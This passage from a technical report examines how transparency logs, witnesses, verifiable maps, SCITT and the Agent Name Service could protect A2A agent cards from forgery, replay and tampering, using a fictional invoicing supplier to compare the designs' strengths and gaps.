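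**Someone replays an old card.** Suppose Alder Paper lets an old domain expire and a fraudster buys it. A registry that still serves the old card can supply a valid inclusion proof, because the card is in the log. Rejecting unlogged cards would not help, for the same reason. Alder Paper's monitor raises no alarm because no new entry has appeared. A client could look for a later card, but an inclusion proof cannot show that none exists. Expiry dates would address this more directly. *Beyond DNS* (2025) describes time-limited addresses and rapid revocation in AgentFacts, the longer description files used with the NANDA index.

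**The publisher lies.** Alder Paper's card falsely states that an outside auditor checks every invoice. The log shows a properly issued card, and Alder Paper will not report itself. If the card names an auditing firm, that firm might find the entry. Otherwise, a customer has to discover the lie some other way. The log does give the customer a dated, signed copy of the claim, which Alder Paper cannot quietly rewrite. If clients accept unlogged cards, however, Alder Paper can make the claim only to selected customers and keep it out of the log.

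### Where the missing issuer matters

When Google found one improper Symantec certificate, it knew to check the company's other certificates. Browsers trust a limited set of root CAs, so a mistake by one casts doubt on everything else it has issued. Agent cards, however, can come from anyone. A forged card in Alder Paper's name may be signed with a key that the fraudster has just created and will never use again. Assigning blame requires that the culprit signed something traceable, and this signature doesn't identify any known party.

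In Trillian's model, the believer already knows of the claimant and has some reason to trust it. Browsers come with a list of CAs for this purpose. Two agents that meet during a task have no such list unless their owners supply one.

Clients also have no agreed rule for which keys belong to which names. A2A lets them fetch a key from the address given in a card or use their own store of trusted keys. One A2A library, zeph-a2a, ignores signatures by default. When its operator turns checking on, it uses only keys that the operator has stored. The same card could therefore pass in one client, fail in another and go unchecked in a third. Alder Paper knows its own keys, but without a common rule it cannot easily convince others that a different key is wrong.

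Nobody can compel publishers to use the log either. Google could do so for web certificates because CAs need Chrome to accept their customers' websites, but A2A clients come from many developers. Ghumare counts six official software kits for the protocol, and they are updated at different times. The JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 four months after the standard did. Even if A2A made logging mandatory, attackers could target clients that had not yet been updated.

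A large registry could require logging for its own listings. Clients could also submit unlogged cards they receive, since Trillian allows the believer or a third party to write claims to the log. These submissions would resemble Chrome's auditing of certificates and would reveal some attacks after the client had acted, but an attacker could still avoid clients that report.

Another gap is how to punish bad claims. Sigsum, a log for software publishers, similarly says of its own arbiter, "There's no official body." Bad claims harm only the publisher's reputation. Google TrustFabric's example relies on the press, regulators and lawsuits, which could hurt PhoneCo or the real Alder Paper. But a fraudster can register another domain and start again after being removed by a registry.

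Reputation scores could fill part of this gap, but an early attempt, ERC-8004, has gone badly. It is a standard for registering and rating agents on public blockchains. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied its use on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as fake or coordinated accounts. The median cost of manipulating a reputation was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

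A simple average gives no protection even to an agent with many good reviews. Xiong and colleagues give a formula for the single rating that would move an agent's average to any chosen target. Their most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so an attacker who wanted to reduce the average to zero would need:

```text
rating = (n + 1) × target − n × current average
       = 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9
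       ≈ −155,045
```

The registry accepts numbers far larger than this. The standard's designers expected clients to count only reviewers they trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to identify such reviewers did not yet exist. Allen and colleagues observe that practical fixes for reputation systems often amount to setting up trusted authorities, which these systems were supposed to avoid.

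An open log also lacks the chains of signatures that help certificate logs keep out junk. Trillian's guide describes a hypothetical log of arbitrary text, which anyone could flood with entries or fill with illegal material. Removing such material is difficult because the log must preserve its history.

Registration under ERC-8004 is open. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% on each blockchain had a valid registration file with at least one declared service. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 registrations, nearly half the total there. Blockchain projects may attract more speculative registrations than a log of business agents would, but the figures show that a small fee alone does not keep placeholders out.

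Junk entries barely affect the proofs, since an inclusion proof in a log of 173,473 entries needs at most 18 hashes. But they make monitoring harder, especially if an attacker submits thousands of cards that mention Alder Paper. The company would then have to find the one dangerous forgery among them, much as Cloudflare's staff had to deal with too many certificate alerts.

### How far domain names fill the gap

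Domain names and web certificates already supply some of what cards lack. A log could require proof that whoever submits a card controls the domain it is for. Agent Community proposes one way to link a card to its domain, using a domain name system record at an address such as `_agent.alderpaper.example`, which can include a public key for the agent. If clients and logs required cards to be signed with this key, they would at least agree on which key to check signatures against.

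The rule would replace the vague claim "this is Alder Paper" with "whoever controls `alderpaper.example` issued this card", which the domain's owner can disprove. The log could also stop strangers from submitting cards for `alderpaper.example`, although a card for another domain could still name Alder Paper as its provider. One domain can have any number of subdomains and cards, so the log would also need limits for each domain.

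If Alder Paper signed cards with the same private key that its website uses for secure connections, an intruder on the web server might be able to sign cards too. Keeping a separate key elsewhere would prevent this, but the intruder could still forge cards by gaining access to the account that controls the domain's records and replacing the public key there.

Domain checks don't stop an attacker who really does control the domain, such as the fraudster at `alder-paper.example` or a hijacker. A CA checks who controls a domain but not whether its agent's invoices are honest. The Agent Name Service's registration authority, which checks domain control before registering an agent, could apply a domain-check rule consistently among its own members, but it would have no power over clients that accept agents from elsewhere.

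Domain names provide a workable rule for linking keys to names and keep some junk out of the log, but they do not get clients to require logging or stop a fraudster who moves to a new domain.

### One fewer party able to forge

Having no CA also has an advantage. If the payment agent's owners get Alder Paper's card-signing key directly from the supplier and store it, no careless CA can replace it. To forge a card, someone would have to steal the private key or persuade the owners to accept a different one.

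In this arrangement, a log is mainly useful for revealing theft of the private key. A log may be less necessary here than for web certificates, whose owners also have to watch for mistakes by hundreds of other organisations. Companies that already know each other therefore have good reason to exchange keys before their agents trade, whether or not they use a log.

The advantage disappears when the payment agent deals with a supplier for the first time. It then has to get the supplier's key from a website, which means relying on CAs again, or from a registry, which could substitute another key.

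Stored keys also make recovery harder. If Alder Paper loses the private key for its website, it can create another and ask a CA for a new certificate, which browsers will accept immediately. If it loses its card-signing key, it has to convince every customer that the replacement is genuine. A fraudster could send them a false notice of a new key, so customers would need to confirm the change through a channel they already trust.

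### Trusting first or checking before use

Certificate transparency lets browsers trust first and check later, a strategy that Trillian calls "Trust But Verify". This strategy requires some initial trust in the claimant, and usually an arbiter who tells believers when that trust was misplaced.

Later checking offers less protection to a payment agent that acts within seconds. Suppose a thief logs a forged card for Alder Paper. The company's monitor reads the log every hour, its staff respond eight hours after an alert, and clients take another nine hours to block the card, about as long as Microsoft took to block Fina's certificates. The total delay could be:

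```text
                            fast log      older log
log publishes the card      1 minute      24 hours
monitor reads the entry     1 hour        1 hour
staff respond               8 hours       8 hours
clients block the card      9 hours       9 hours
total                       about 18 h    42 hours
```

If clients made ten payments an hour using the forged card, the thief would receive about 180 payments with the faster log and 420 with the older one. The faster log helps, but most of the remaining delay comes from people and from distributing the block. Allen and colleagues similarly note that reputation records bad behaviour only after the harm has happened. They add that blockchain payments are final, so no platform operator can reverse them.

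Alternatively, a strict client can check a card before using it, starting by requiring an inclusion proof instead of an SCT. The Trillian project advises against SCTs as the default for new systems because they are promises that someone must later verify. If publishers attached inclusion proofs to their cards, clients would not have to tell the log operator which suppliers interest them.

An inclusion proof shows only that the card is in the log. The payment agent could fetch and verify the proof one second after the thief submitted the card, long before Alder Paper had seen it. To give the owner a chance to object, clients could wait to accept a new card until it had been in the log for, say, two days. They would also need a way to learn of an objection, such as a later entry signed by a key they already trust.

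A two-day wait would also delay legitimate cards. A supplier could not start trading on the day it published its first card, and a change of address would take two days to reach customers. If a thief stole Alder Paper's key, the wait would delay the replacement just when customers needed it. The wait would not help if the owner had no monitor, or if the card came from a look-alike domain that the owner's search missed.

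Trillian suggests basing the choice of strategy on the stakes and the claimant's reputation. The payment agent could ask a newly discovered agent for a price immediately, because a wrong answer might cost little. It could also immediately pay a known supplier at an unchanged address, but hold a payment to new bank details until a person had telephoned the supplier on a number from the original contract. Allen and colleagues also propose spending limits and automatic cut-offs for unusual payments, which would reduce the loss if a forged card went undetected.

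## Public logs for software and keys that owners publish themselves

Programmers who share their own code online are in much the same position as Alder Paper, because they publish it themselves and no CA vouches for it. Users of encrypted messaging apps also depend on keys that their own devices create. Engineers have built public logs for both code and keys, which address different parts of the agent card problem.

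### One hash for each version of a Go module

A module is a bundle of code in the programming language Go that other programs can use. Its author puts it on an ordinary code-hosting site and labels each release with a version number. Other developers download it with the `go` command, either from the host or through a proxy, a server that keeps copies. The command saves each module's hash in a project file called `go.sum`, and later downloads must match that hash. Originally, the first download was unprotected because there was no earlier hash to compare it with.

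*Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) closed the gap by defining a correct download as "the same code everyone else downloads". Under this definition, authors don't need signing keys, and nobody has to work out who wrote what. Even the author can't change a release after publishing it.

Suppose that Alder Paper's programmers want version 1.2.0 of a fictional module called `ledger`.

1. The `go` command downloads the module and computes its hash.
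2. It asks Go's checksum database, which the Go team at Google runs, for the hash of that version.
3. If nobody has asked for this version before, the database fetches the module itself and adds the hash to a transparency log.
4. The database replies with the log entry and a checkpoint. The command checks that the entry is in the log, and that the log still contains everything in the last checkpoint the command saved.
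5. The command compares the two hashes. If they match, it saves the hash in `go.sum` and won't need to ask again for that project.

Now suppose that an intruder at the hosting site replaces the code a few months after the first download:

```text
log entry from March    ledger v1.2.0    hash 7c1e...
download in June        ledger v1.2.0    hash b94a...
```

The command reports a security error and stops. It also stops if the database can't supply a hash, because otherwise an attacker could defeat the check by blocking the connection. According to Go's page about the service, this check has been on by default since version 1.13.

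Developers can still ignore a warning. In *go.sum security error*, Chubin (2021) described a hash mismatch that appeared when he built a project with an older version of Go than the one that had written his `go.sum`. The error message warned that someone might have replaced the code or intercepted the download, but he deleted the saved hash and tried again.

The database operator claims that each version has only one hash. Anyone can check this by looking for a version that appears twice, as transparency.dev points out in its example of the Claimant Model. The person checking doesn't need to know what the author meant to publish. Andrew Ayer, who found Symantec's `example.com` certificates, has run such a check since 2020 with a program called Source Spotter. He describes it in *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025).

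Source Spotter also checks that Go's own compiler and tools, whose hashes are in the same log, match their source code. The Go team made these programs reproducible, so the same source code always yields the same file. Source Spotter builds each release from source and compares the result with the logged hash. By October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 releases since Go 1.21, counting each operating system and processor type separately. Ayer had to make an exception for Go 1.9.2rc2, a mistaken release with an invalid version number, because nobody can remove it from the log.

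For ordinary modules, the log shows only that everyone received the same code. If an intruder takes over the author's account and releases a malicious version 1.2.1, everyone receives that version and no hashes conflict. transparency.dev's *Add tamper checking to a package manager* therefore recommends telling authors about new releases, since they can best judge whether a release is theirs. An author can also compare the logged hash with a hash of the code on their own computer, which Valsorda considers far more practical than asking every author to manage keys.

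The check also depends on the software that performs it. In August 2026, OSV, a public vulnerability database, listed two flaws in Go's client. *GO-2026-6179* (2026) describes how a malicious proxy could forge parts of the log's tree and get its own code past the check. *GO-2026-6180* (2026) describes how a malicious checksum database, working with a proxy, could serve code that was not in the log at all. Someone examining the log would have found nothing wrong in either case. OSV lists all versions before the fixes as affected. To find out whether anyone had used the flaws against them, developers had to delete their saved hashes and download everything again.

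### One card for each agent and number

A log could apply Go's rule to agent cards by recording one hash for each combination of agent name and card number. The log's operator would fetch the card from the well-known address on Alder Paper's domain, as Go's database fetches a module from its source. This would also protect unsigned cards, which is an advantage because A2A makes signing optional.

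The number would need a new field, because A2A's `version` field gives the agent's version, not the card's. Suppose Alder Paper is now on card 7.

| Event | Result under the matching rule |
|---|---|
| A registry changes the payment address in its copy of card 7 | Clients that check the log find a different hash and refuse the copy |
| Alder Paper edits card 7 but keeps the number | Those clients refuse the edited card |
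| The log's operator records a second hash for card 7 | Anyone reading the log can find the duplicate |
| An intruder on Alder Paper's website publishes card 8 | No mismatch |
| A fraudster publishes card 1 for `alder-paper.example` | No mismatch |
| A registry serves card 6 after card 7 has replaced it | No mismatch |
| Card 7 falsely claims that an outside auditor checks invoices | No mismatch |

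The rule works well against a dishonest registry but badly against anyone who can publish a new card. It could even block Alder Paper temporarily. If the intruder logs a card 8 first, clients will refuse the company's genuine card 8, and Alder Paper will have to skip to card 9.

A server that rewrites its card for each request would break the rule constantly. Its operator would have to either give every version a separate name or number, or publish one fixed card and send customer-specific details some other way.

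### Sigsum and stolen keys

Go's log contains no signatures by authors, but Sigsum, the log for software publishers, includes the publisher's signature in every entry. The rest of each 128-byte entry is a file's checksum and a hash of the publisher's public key. The log doesn't store the file or the publisher's name.

Sigsum's *Getting started* demonstrates the process with a one-line program. With an agent card in its place, it would go as follows:

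1. Alder Paper signs the card's checksum and submits it to the log.
2. About ten seconds later it receives a proof of logging, which it distributes with the card.
3. The payment agent checks the card, the signature and the proof. It needs no network connection for this, only Alder Paper's public key and a list of the logs and witnesses it trusts.
4. Alder Paper's monitor reads the log and lists every signature made with the company's key.

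If a thief signs a card with Alder Paper's stolen key and logs it so that strict clients will accept it, the company can compare the monitor's list with its own records:

```text
signatures in the log     Alder Paper's records
checksum 7138...          card 6
checksum a40c...          card 7
checksum e95b...          no record
```

The third signature means that either someone else has the key or an employee forgot to record a card. In Sigsum's hypothetical example, a key owner reacts to such an entry with "I did not sign anything in the middle of the night." Alder Paper can start investigating without having seen the thief's card.

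Sigsum's design assumes that all clients are strict, as Möller explains in *TKey sign-if-logged pre-release* (2026). Sigsum doesn't help against a fraudster who uses a different key. Its entries contain no names, so Alder Paper can't search them for cards that mention it. At ten seconds per proof, the log would also be far too slow for a server that signs a new card for each request.

Sigsum has less of a track record than Go's log. The project's tools first included built-in settings for production logs and witnesses in version 0.13.0, according to its release notes. In April 2026, Möller was still looking for people to test a Sigsum tool for the TKey, a USB security device.

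### Proving which card is current

Neither Go's log nor Sigsum's would stop a registry from replaying card 6 after Alder Paper has replaced it. Valsorda found the same limitation in 2025 when he built a log of encryption keys listed by email address (*Building a Transparent Keyserver*). A client could verify that a key was in the log but not that it was the latest one for that address.

The provider of an encrypted messaging app usually keeps the directory of users' public keys. A dishonest provider could give Bob a false key for Alice and read what he sends her. Key transparency makes the provider commit to the directory in a form that Alice and Bob can both check. Valsorda names Apple, WhatsApp and Signal among the companies that have deployed it.

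A verifiable map is a Merkle tree arranged by name instead of by date. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) describes one with a fixed place for every possible SHA-256 hash. The hash of `alderpaper.example` determines where the entry for that name goes. A client that looks there receives either the entry or a proof that the place is empty. There are 2^256 places, but almost all are empty, so software can still compute the tree's root.

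A map's operator can replace an entry and publish a new root without showing what else changed. CONIKS, an early research design for messaging keys, used a tree of this general kind. Hicks notes that looking up a key in such a tree takes little work, but proving that nobody has removed anything takes work proportional to the tree's size. In certificate transparency's tree, that proof takes little work, and it is the lookup that grows with the size of the tree.

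Eijdenberg and colleagues combined logs and maps in a log-backed map. One log records every change, the map holds the result, and a second log records each root of the map.

| What a client can prove cheaply | Log | Map | Log-backed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| This card is in the record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There is no card for this name | No | Yes | Yes |
| This is the current card | No | No | Yes |
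| Nobody has removed an earlier entry | Yes | No | Yes |

A client still has no quick way to confirm that the operator applied every change correctly. An auditor has to download the whole log and rebuild the map to check this.

The IETF is now writing a standard for key transparency. McMillion and Linker (2026), in *Key Transparency Protocol*, a draft from November, give each change to a user's keys a version number and store every version under its own place in the map. To find the latest version, a client looks up versions 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on until one is missing, then narrows the gap. If Alder Paper's cards were numbered from 0 and the latest was 6, the lookups would be:

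```text
version 0    present
version 1    present
version 3    present
version 7    absent
version 5    present
version 6    present    so 6 is the latest
```

The client checks a proof for each answer. The server can't prove a different latest version from the same root, because it would need a proof that version 6 is absent or that version 7 is present. The number of lookups grows slowly as versions are added. For an agent on its thousandth card, the client would need 20 lookups, eleven to find a missing version and nine more to find the latest version before it. The server can send all the proofs in one reply.

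With such a map, the payment agent can reject a replayed card 5 because card 6 exists. Alder Paper can also withdraw a card without replacing it, by publishing a new version stating that it has no valid card. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) suggests a similar "tombstone" entry for names that have moved between logs.

A dishonest server could avoid both by answering from an old copy of the map. The IETF design therefore timestamps each root, and clients reject any answer older than a set limit. If the limit is one hour, a withdrawn card could stay usable for up to an hour. A client that stores cards would have to repeat the lookup every hour, which is more work than checking one inclusion proof and keeping it.

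The map also doesn't show whether an update came from the owner or a thief. If the thief publishes card 7, the map correctly shows it as the latest, and Alder Paper has to notice that it didn't publish that card. In one version of the IETF design, a client that relied on a very recent entry must check later that the entry is still there. This lets the client detect whether the server removed the entry before the owner could see it.

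McMillion also warns about messaging providers that list keys under internal account numbers and translate usernames into those numbers outside the map. Such a provider could send Bob to an account it controls, and every proof would still succeed, which McMillion considers equivalent to having no key transparency at all. An agent registry would have the same weakness if it translated "Alder Paper Invoicing" into `agent-4821` and logged only the cards for `agent-4821`, so the translation has to go in the map too.

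A public map would reveal names that may be private. The IETF design and Valsorda's server therefore replace each name with the output of a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the operator can compute but anyone can check. Valsorda also stores a hash of each key instead of the key itself, so that nobody can hide an offensive message in an entry he cannot delete. Agent cards contain much more free text than keys do, so a log of cards would have a greater need to store hashes instead of the content.

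Logs for ordinary software are getting some of these abilities. Valsorda and others are working on Verifiable Indexes, which would let clients look up entries in an existing log by name. In late 2025, Valsorda expected them to be ready for production by the end of 2026.

### How witnesses limit split views

The operator of a log or map can show different contents to different people. In Go's design, the client remembers the last checkpoint it received. An operator that shows one developer a false tree must keep showing it to that developer and nobody else, or the next consistency check will fail. Cox and Valsorda considered having three or five independent servers certify each module by majority. They rejected the idea because it cost more and still would not reveal an attacker who had broken into most of the servers.

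Newer logs use witnesses, which check only that a log has grown without losing anything:

1. The log's operator adds an entry, which takes the log from 1,000 entries to 1,001, and signs a new checkpoint.
2. The operator sends the checkpoint to each witness, with a consistency proof from the last one that witness signed.
3. The witness checks the proof, signs the new checkpoint, and remembers it in place of the old one.
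4. The operator publishes the checkpoint with the witnesses' signatures.
5. Clients and monitors accept it only if enough witnesses have signed.

Suppose that the operator shows the payment agent a tree with a thief's card as entry 1,001, and shows Alder Paper's monitor a tree with something harmless in that position. An honest witness that has signed one of these checkpoints won't sign the other, because no consistency proof can connect them. The operator therefore needs a separate group of witnesses for each tree. Whether it can find two such groups depends on how many signatures people require:

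```text
witnesses in both groups ≥ c + m − n

n = witnesses in total
c = signatures the client requires
m = signatures the monitor requires

n = 3,   c = 2,  m = 2      at least 1 in both
n = 10,  c = 3,  m = 3      possibly none
n = 10,  c = 3,  m = 8      at least 1 in both
```

If three signatures out of ten are enough for everyone, the operator can get three witnesses to sign one tree and three others to sign the second. The attack works even though all six witnesses behave honestly. Valsorda notes that monitors would then need signatures from at least eight of the ten.

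The overlap also has to include an honest witness. If a monitor requires two signatures out of three, the groups may share only one witness, which can sign both trees if it is dishonest. Requiring all three signatures would prevent this, but the monitor would then raise an alarm whenever one witness was offline.

Valsorda's own server illustrates the problem. It requires signatures from two of three witnesses, which are run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys. Geomys, Valsorda's company, also runs the log. If it were dishonest, it could pair its own signature with Google's on one tree and with Mullvad's on another. The server is a demonstration, but a registry that ran one of its own witnesses would create the same risk.

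A witness doesn't read the entries, so it will sign a log full of forged cards as long as the log only grows. It also can't ensure that monitors see the newest checkpoint. Valsorda's first version let the operator hide a new entry from monitors by giving them an old checkpoint with valid signatures. He fixed this by having monitors check the timestamps on the witnesses' signatures.

Witnesses take few resources to run because each stores only one checkpoint per log. A shared project, the Witness Network, now maintains lists of logs, and participating witnesses add the listed logs automatically. Much of the network is still experimental. transparency.dev lists a development witness and a staging witness run by Google, with a production one in preparation, and warns that nobody should rely on the development witness, which Valsorda's server uses, "for any reason". Geomys' *The Navigli Staging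 Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs". IPng Networks, the small company that also runs certificate logs, promises to support its testing witness until December 2029. A log of agent cards could get witnesses easily in 2026, but its operator would probably want firmer commitments than most of these if the log were protecting payments.

### SCITT and the rules for getting into a log

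Go, Sigsum and the messaging apps each log one kind of claim. The IETF's RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., June 2026), describes a more general design, better known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Many issuers can use the same log, and a single issuer signs each statement in it.

Alder Paper would sign a statement containing its card, or the card's hash, and send it to a transparency service, which is SCITT's name for the log and its operator. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it admits. If the statement passes, the service adds it to the log and returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof signed by the service. Alder Paper attaches the receipt to the statement. The payment agent checks both signatures and the proof, and refuses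 the card if any check fails.

The receipt is evidence that the statement is already in the log, whereas an SCT is a promise of later inclusion. But what a reader can infer from it about Alder Paper depends on the service's registration policy. One service might accept a statement from anyone with a key, so the fraudster could get a valid receipt for a card that names Alder Paper. Another might require proof of control over `alderpaper.example`. A third might admit only companies whose registration papers its staff have checked, which would come close to bringing back a CA.

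A policy could also enforce the matching rule by rejecting a second card with the same number. It could require an expiry date, limit how many cards each domain may submit, or require the old key to sign the new one. Each of these rules would remove a weakness of an open log but give the service's operator more power to exclude legitimate publishers. The payment agent's owners therefore need to know a service's policy before they decide how much to trust its receipts.

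SCITT allows many issuers, so others besides Alder Paper can make claims about its agent. If its card mentions an outside auditor, the auditor can register its own signed statement about the same card. The payment agent can then ask for the auditor's statement and receipt instead of relying on Alder Paper's word. The client still needs the auditor's key and, as TRUSTe's record shows, some reason to trust its audits.

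SCITT had little track record by late 2026. The working group's document list, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, showed in 2026 that the companion standard for submitting statements and fetching receipts was still awaiting publication by the RFC Editor.

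## Systems that record agent cards in public logs

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is an attempt to build a SCITT-style log for AI agents. An agent enters the log only after a registration authority confirms that the applicant controls the agent's domain. Sigstore ties a card to the software build that produced it, and ERC-8004 registers agents on a blockchain. All three systems create public records, but those records often don't include the card itself.

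### The Agent Name Service in late 2026

ANS gives each agent a name made of a version number and a domain, such as `ans://v1.0.0.agents.alderpaper.example`. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) described the current design in April. It was an individual submission to the IETF, without a working group's backing, and it expired on 15 October.

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard, and in November it took ANS on as a project with eleven supporting organisations. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026) reports that the specification now consists of seven documents, all at version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0. The project's site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, calls them "drafts under active development", so details of the April design may still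 change.

Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* lists proposals from Verisign, Identity Digital and others that compete with ANS. The IETF held a special session on the subject in July 2026 but had not formed a working group when the article appeared.

The software is more developed than the standard. GoDaddy, the domain-name company that employs Courtney, published *ans* (2026), which contains a registration authority, a log and an offline verifier. Its demonstration registers an agent and verifies the receipt from the log. In June, however, the default settings accepted any domain records, and a working domain check was still on the list of tasks for volunteers. The demonstration therefore tests the log much better than it tests the rule for admitting agents to it. GoDaddy also runs a live service with a public log, and the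 company's *Discover Verified AI Agents* describes domain checks on that service.

The only known usage figure comes from GoDaddy, which in April 2026 counted agents from outside the company "in the thousands" (TheDomains, *godaddy q1 2026 earnings report*, 2026). No independent audit of the figure or the log is known. The figure counts registrations, so it does not show how many clients check the log before dealing with an agent.

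### From the domain check to the log entry

Suppose Alder Paper registers version 1.0.0 of its invoicing agent.

1. Alder Paper sends the authority its domain, the version number, a display name, at least one address for the agent, and a request for an identity certificate. It may also send a description of the agent in a field called `agentCardContent`, but the draft doesn't require one.
2. The authority asks Alder Paper to place a particular value in its domain records or on its website. Many CAs use the same automated method, ACME, before they issue web certificates.
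3. The authority obtains two certificates. The server certificate is an ordinary web certificate for the domain, which Alder Paper can also supply itself. The identity certificate comes from a private CA and contains the full ANS name, including the version.
4. The authority signs a record of the registration and sends it to the log, which checks that signature and adds the entry. The draft calls this step the "point of no return".
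5. The authority sends Alder Paper the certificates and the text of several domain records, which Alder Paper publishes.

The draft is inconsistent about the order of the last two steps. Elsewhere in the draft, an outside domain becomes active only after the authority has verified its published records, and GoDaddy's code follows that order.

An agent needs two certificates because its domain stays the same while its software changes. Alder Paper can keep one server certificate through many versions, but each new version gets its own identity certificate and log entry. The rules for public CAs don't allow `ans://` names in web certificates, so a private CA has to issue the identity certificate. Clients then have to install that CA's root themselves.

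Alder Paper chooses the version number, and the authority never inspects the running code. If Alder Paper replaces its model but keeps the same number, the log does not record the change.

Adapted to the supplier and shortened, the draft's sample log entry looks like this:

```json
{
  "ansName": "ans://v1.0.0.agents.alderpaper.example",
  "eventType": "AGENT_REGISTERED",
  "agent": {
    "host": "agents.alderpaper.example",
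    "name": "Alder Paper Invoicing",
    "version": "v1.0.0",
    "providerId": "PID-5107"
  },
  "attestations": {
    "identityCert": { "fingerprint": "SHA256:41c7..." },
    "serverCert":   { "fingerprint": "SHA256:9e02..." },
    "dnsRecordsProvisioned": {
      "_ans": "v=ans1; version=v1.0.0; p=a2a; url=https://agents.alderpaper.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
      "_ans-badge": "v=ans-badge1; version=v1.0.0; url=..."
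    },
    "domainValidation": "ACME-DNS-01"
  },
  "raId": "id-A"
}
```

The fingerprints are hashes of the two certificates. The `_ans` record gives clients the location of the agent card, and the `_ans-badge` record points them to this log entry. A third domain record, which the sample entry omits, holds the hash of the server certificate.

So the entry commits to the card's address, and to neither the card nor its hash.

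### Which bytes the authority hashes

The draft does provide for a hash of the agent's description, but working out what it covers takes some care, because three files are involved:

- **The A2A card** is the file that Alder Paper's developers write and A2A clients read.
- **The registration metadata** is the optional `agentCardContent` from step 1. ANS's developer tools produce it by translating the A2A card into the authority's format.
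- **The Trust Card** is an optional signed file at a separate address on Alder Paper's domain. It repeats much of the same information and adds ANS fields and a receipt from the log.

The authority puts the registration metadata into canonical form, hashes it, and logs the hash. ANS's integrity monitor later hashes the Trust Card and compares the result with the logged value. Neither calculation uses the A2A card. The authority fetches and hashes that card once, at registration, to compare it with an "expected" value, but the draft's list of registration fields doesn't include this value, and the sample entry doesn't preserve the result.

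Hashes of the complete metadata and Trust Card files would never match, even for an honest publisher. In the worked example in *Agent Name Service*, GoDaddy's design document from around April, the Trust Card has an `ansName` field that the metadata lacks. It also carries the log's receipt, which can't exist until the metadata's hash is in the log. A monitor would have to remove these additions before comparing the files, and neither the draft nor the design document defines how.

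The draft calls the logged hash `agentCardHash` and the design document calls it `capabilities_hash`, but the sample entries in both documents contain neither. The design document describes one planned check as "not yet active" because log entries first need to contain the hash. By September, GoDaddy was telling customers on its website that the log held a hash of each agent's capabilities and endpoints, and that a monitor compared card hashes with registration data. GoDaddy may have added the hash in the meantime, or the website may describe the design more than the service. Entries in the company's public log would show whether the hash has been added.

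Even when the hash is present, it is useful mainly to Alder Paper, which can recognise its own hash. Others can tell that the description changed between two versions, but not whether the change was a spelling correction or a new payment address.

The plain-text fields help more. A monitor can search the log for domains that resemble `alder-paper.example` and for display names that contain "Alder Paper". ANS doesn't require display names to be unique, so a fraudster with a look-alike domain could use the supplier's exact name, and the search would find it. But the fraudster could also register as "Invoice Service" and put "Alder Paper" only in the A2A card, which the monitor never sees. According to the design document, such an impostor can register, and the defence is that the new domain starts without any history.

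### Bronze, silver and gold

A client that wants to deal with `agents.alderpaper.example` can run up to three checks. ANS names the levels after medals:

| Level | What the client adds | What an attacker needs to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The usual check of the web certificate | A certificate for the domain from any public CA |
| Silver | A comparison between the server certificate and the hash in the domain's records | Control of the signed domain records as well |
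| Gold | A check that the log contains a registration with this certificate | A matching entry in a log the client accepts |

The level describes the client's work, not the agent's quality, so two clients can connect to the same agent at the same moment and reach different levels.

Silver would stop the attacker who tricked Harbour Trust, the fictional CA, into certifying the wrong key for Alder Paper's domain, because the attacker cannot change the hash in that domain's records. The check works only if the domain uses DNSSEC, a system of signatures on domain records. ANS warns publishers who don't have DNSSEC but registers them anyway, and the client then checks only the web certificate.

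Gold has a similar weakness. The client can check a receipt attached to the Trust Card without contacting anyone, but most agents have no Trust Card, so the client has to fetch the receipt from the log. In Courtney and colleagues' design, a client that can't reach the log falls back to silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block the connection can therefore remove the third check. Go's software stops in the same situation, which is safer but blocks its users whenever the log is down.

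The client also needs a way to identify a trustworthy log. The software library *ans-verify 0.1.5* reads the log's address from the `_ans-badge` record and by default accepts any host listed there. Hijackers who control Alder Paper's domain records could point that record to a log they created and filled themselves. GoDaddy's separate command-line verifier downloads the log's public keys from the log itself unless the user supplies a key, so it would accept the hijackers' keys too. Both tools let users specify which logs or keys they trust, but with the defaults, a valid inclusion proof may show only that an entry is in some log, which could be the hijackers' own.

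None of the three levels includes a check of the agent card's contents. At the gold level, the payment agent can verify that it has reached the server registered for `agents.alderpaper.example`, but not that the card on that server is the one Alder Paper wrote.

### What the integrity monitor would catch

The Agent Integrity Monitor checks the contents. Unlike the monitors in certificate transparency, it treats each log entry as correct and looks for live records or files that no longer match it.

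Suppose an intruder gets into Alder Paper's systems and makes one change at a time:

| Change | Would the monitor notice? |
|---|---|
| The `_ans` record points to a card on another site | Yes |
| The website uses a different server certificate | Yes in GoDaddy's design document; the April draft doesn't list this check |
| The Trust Card has a new payment address | Only if Alder Paper hosts a Trust Card and the monitor has an earlier hash |
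| The A2A card has a new payment address | No, under the April draft |
| The agent runs a different model with the same files | No |

The fourth row matters most for A2A clients. The intruder edits the `url` in `agent-card.json` to lead to `pay.fraud.example`. The domain records, the server's certificate and the Trust Card stay the same, so a monitor that follows the draft finds nothing wrong. It could detect the edit if Alder Paper's Trust Card listed the A2A card among its "schemas", the linked files whose hashes the monitor also checks, but the draft's sample Trust Card has no such entry.

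GoDaddy's design document comes closer to covering this case. For an agent with a fixed card, one of its tables specifies a logged hash of the file at the `_ans` address, which here is the A2A card. If the live service logs this hash, comparing it with the file's current hash would reveal the edit, but the sample entries do not include it.

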